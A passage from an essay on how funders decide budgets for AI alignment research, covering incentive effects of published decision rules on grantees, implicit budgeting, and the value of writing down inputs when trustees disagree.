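If a funder published the rule that it would cut alignment research to 46% once the yearly chance of a reversal fell to 1.5%, some researchers would leave as soon as the evidence began to improve, before any cut. Those who stayed would know that alarming results protected their jobs. Keeping the estimate private would prevent the early departures but not the incentive to report alarming results, because grantees can usually guess what their funder wants to hear. The safeguards suggested for the keep-or-close funder, a year's pay on closure and an outside judge of the evidence,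 would help with both problems.

A funder that chooses a budget without a calculation still makes one implicitly. Knight criticised English fire authorities for basing their spending on their budgets rather than their risk, and foundations could do the same in an AI boom. Coefficient Giving and Reid both give the expected growth of philanthropy as a reason to spend faster now. The argument has merit, because a dollar saved for a richer future will compete with more philanthropic money. But a budget that rises because donors are richer will also fall when they are poorer, and neither change is evidence of whether alignment is hard.

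Writing the inputs down also shows people what they disagree about. Two trustees who argue over whether to spend $200m or $400m may find that they agree about the chance of a reversal and differ only on whether the field could double in a year. They can look into that by asking grantees how long their last ten hires took. Without the calculation, each might think the other was too worried or too relaxed.

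The case for formal methods is therefore much stronger for setting the overall budget than for choosing individual grants. A funder could spend a few days each year estimating the budget with low, middle and high inputs, and still leave its grantmakers free to back an unproven founder within that budget. Coefficient Giving can approve a $160m grant in six weeks, so a few days would hardly slow it down.
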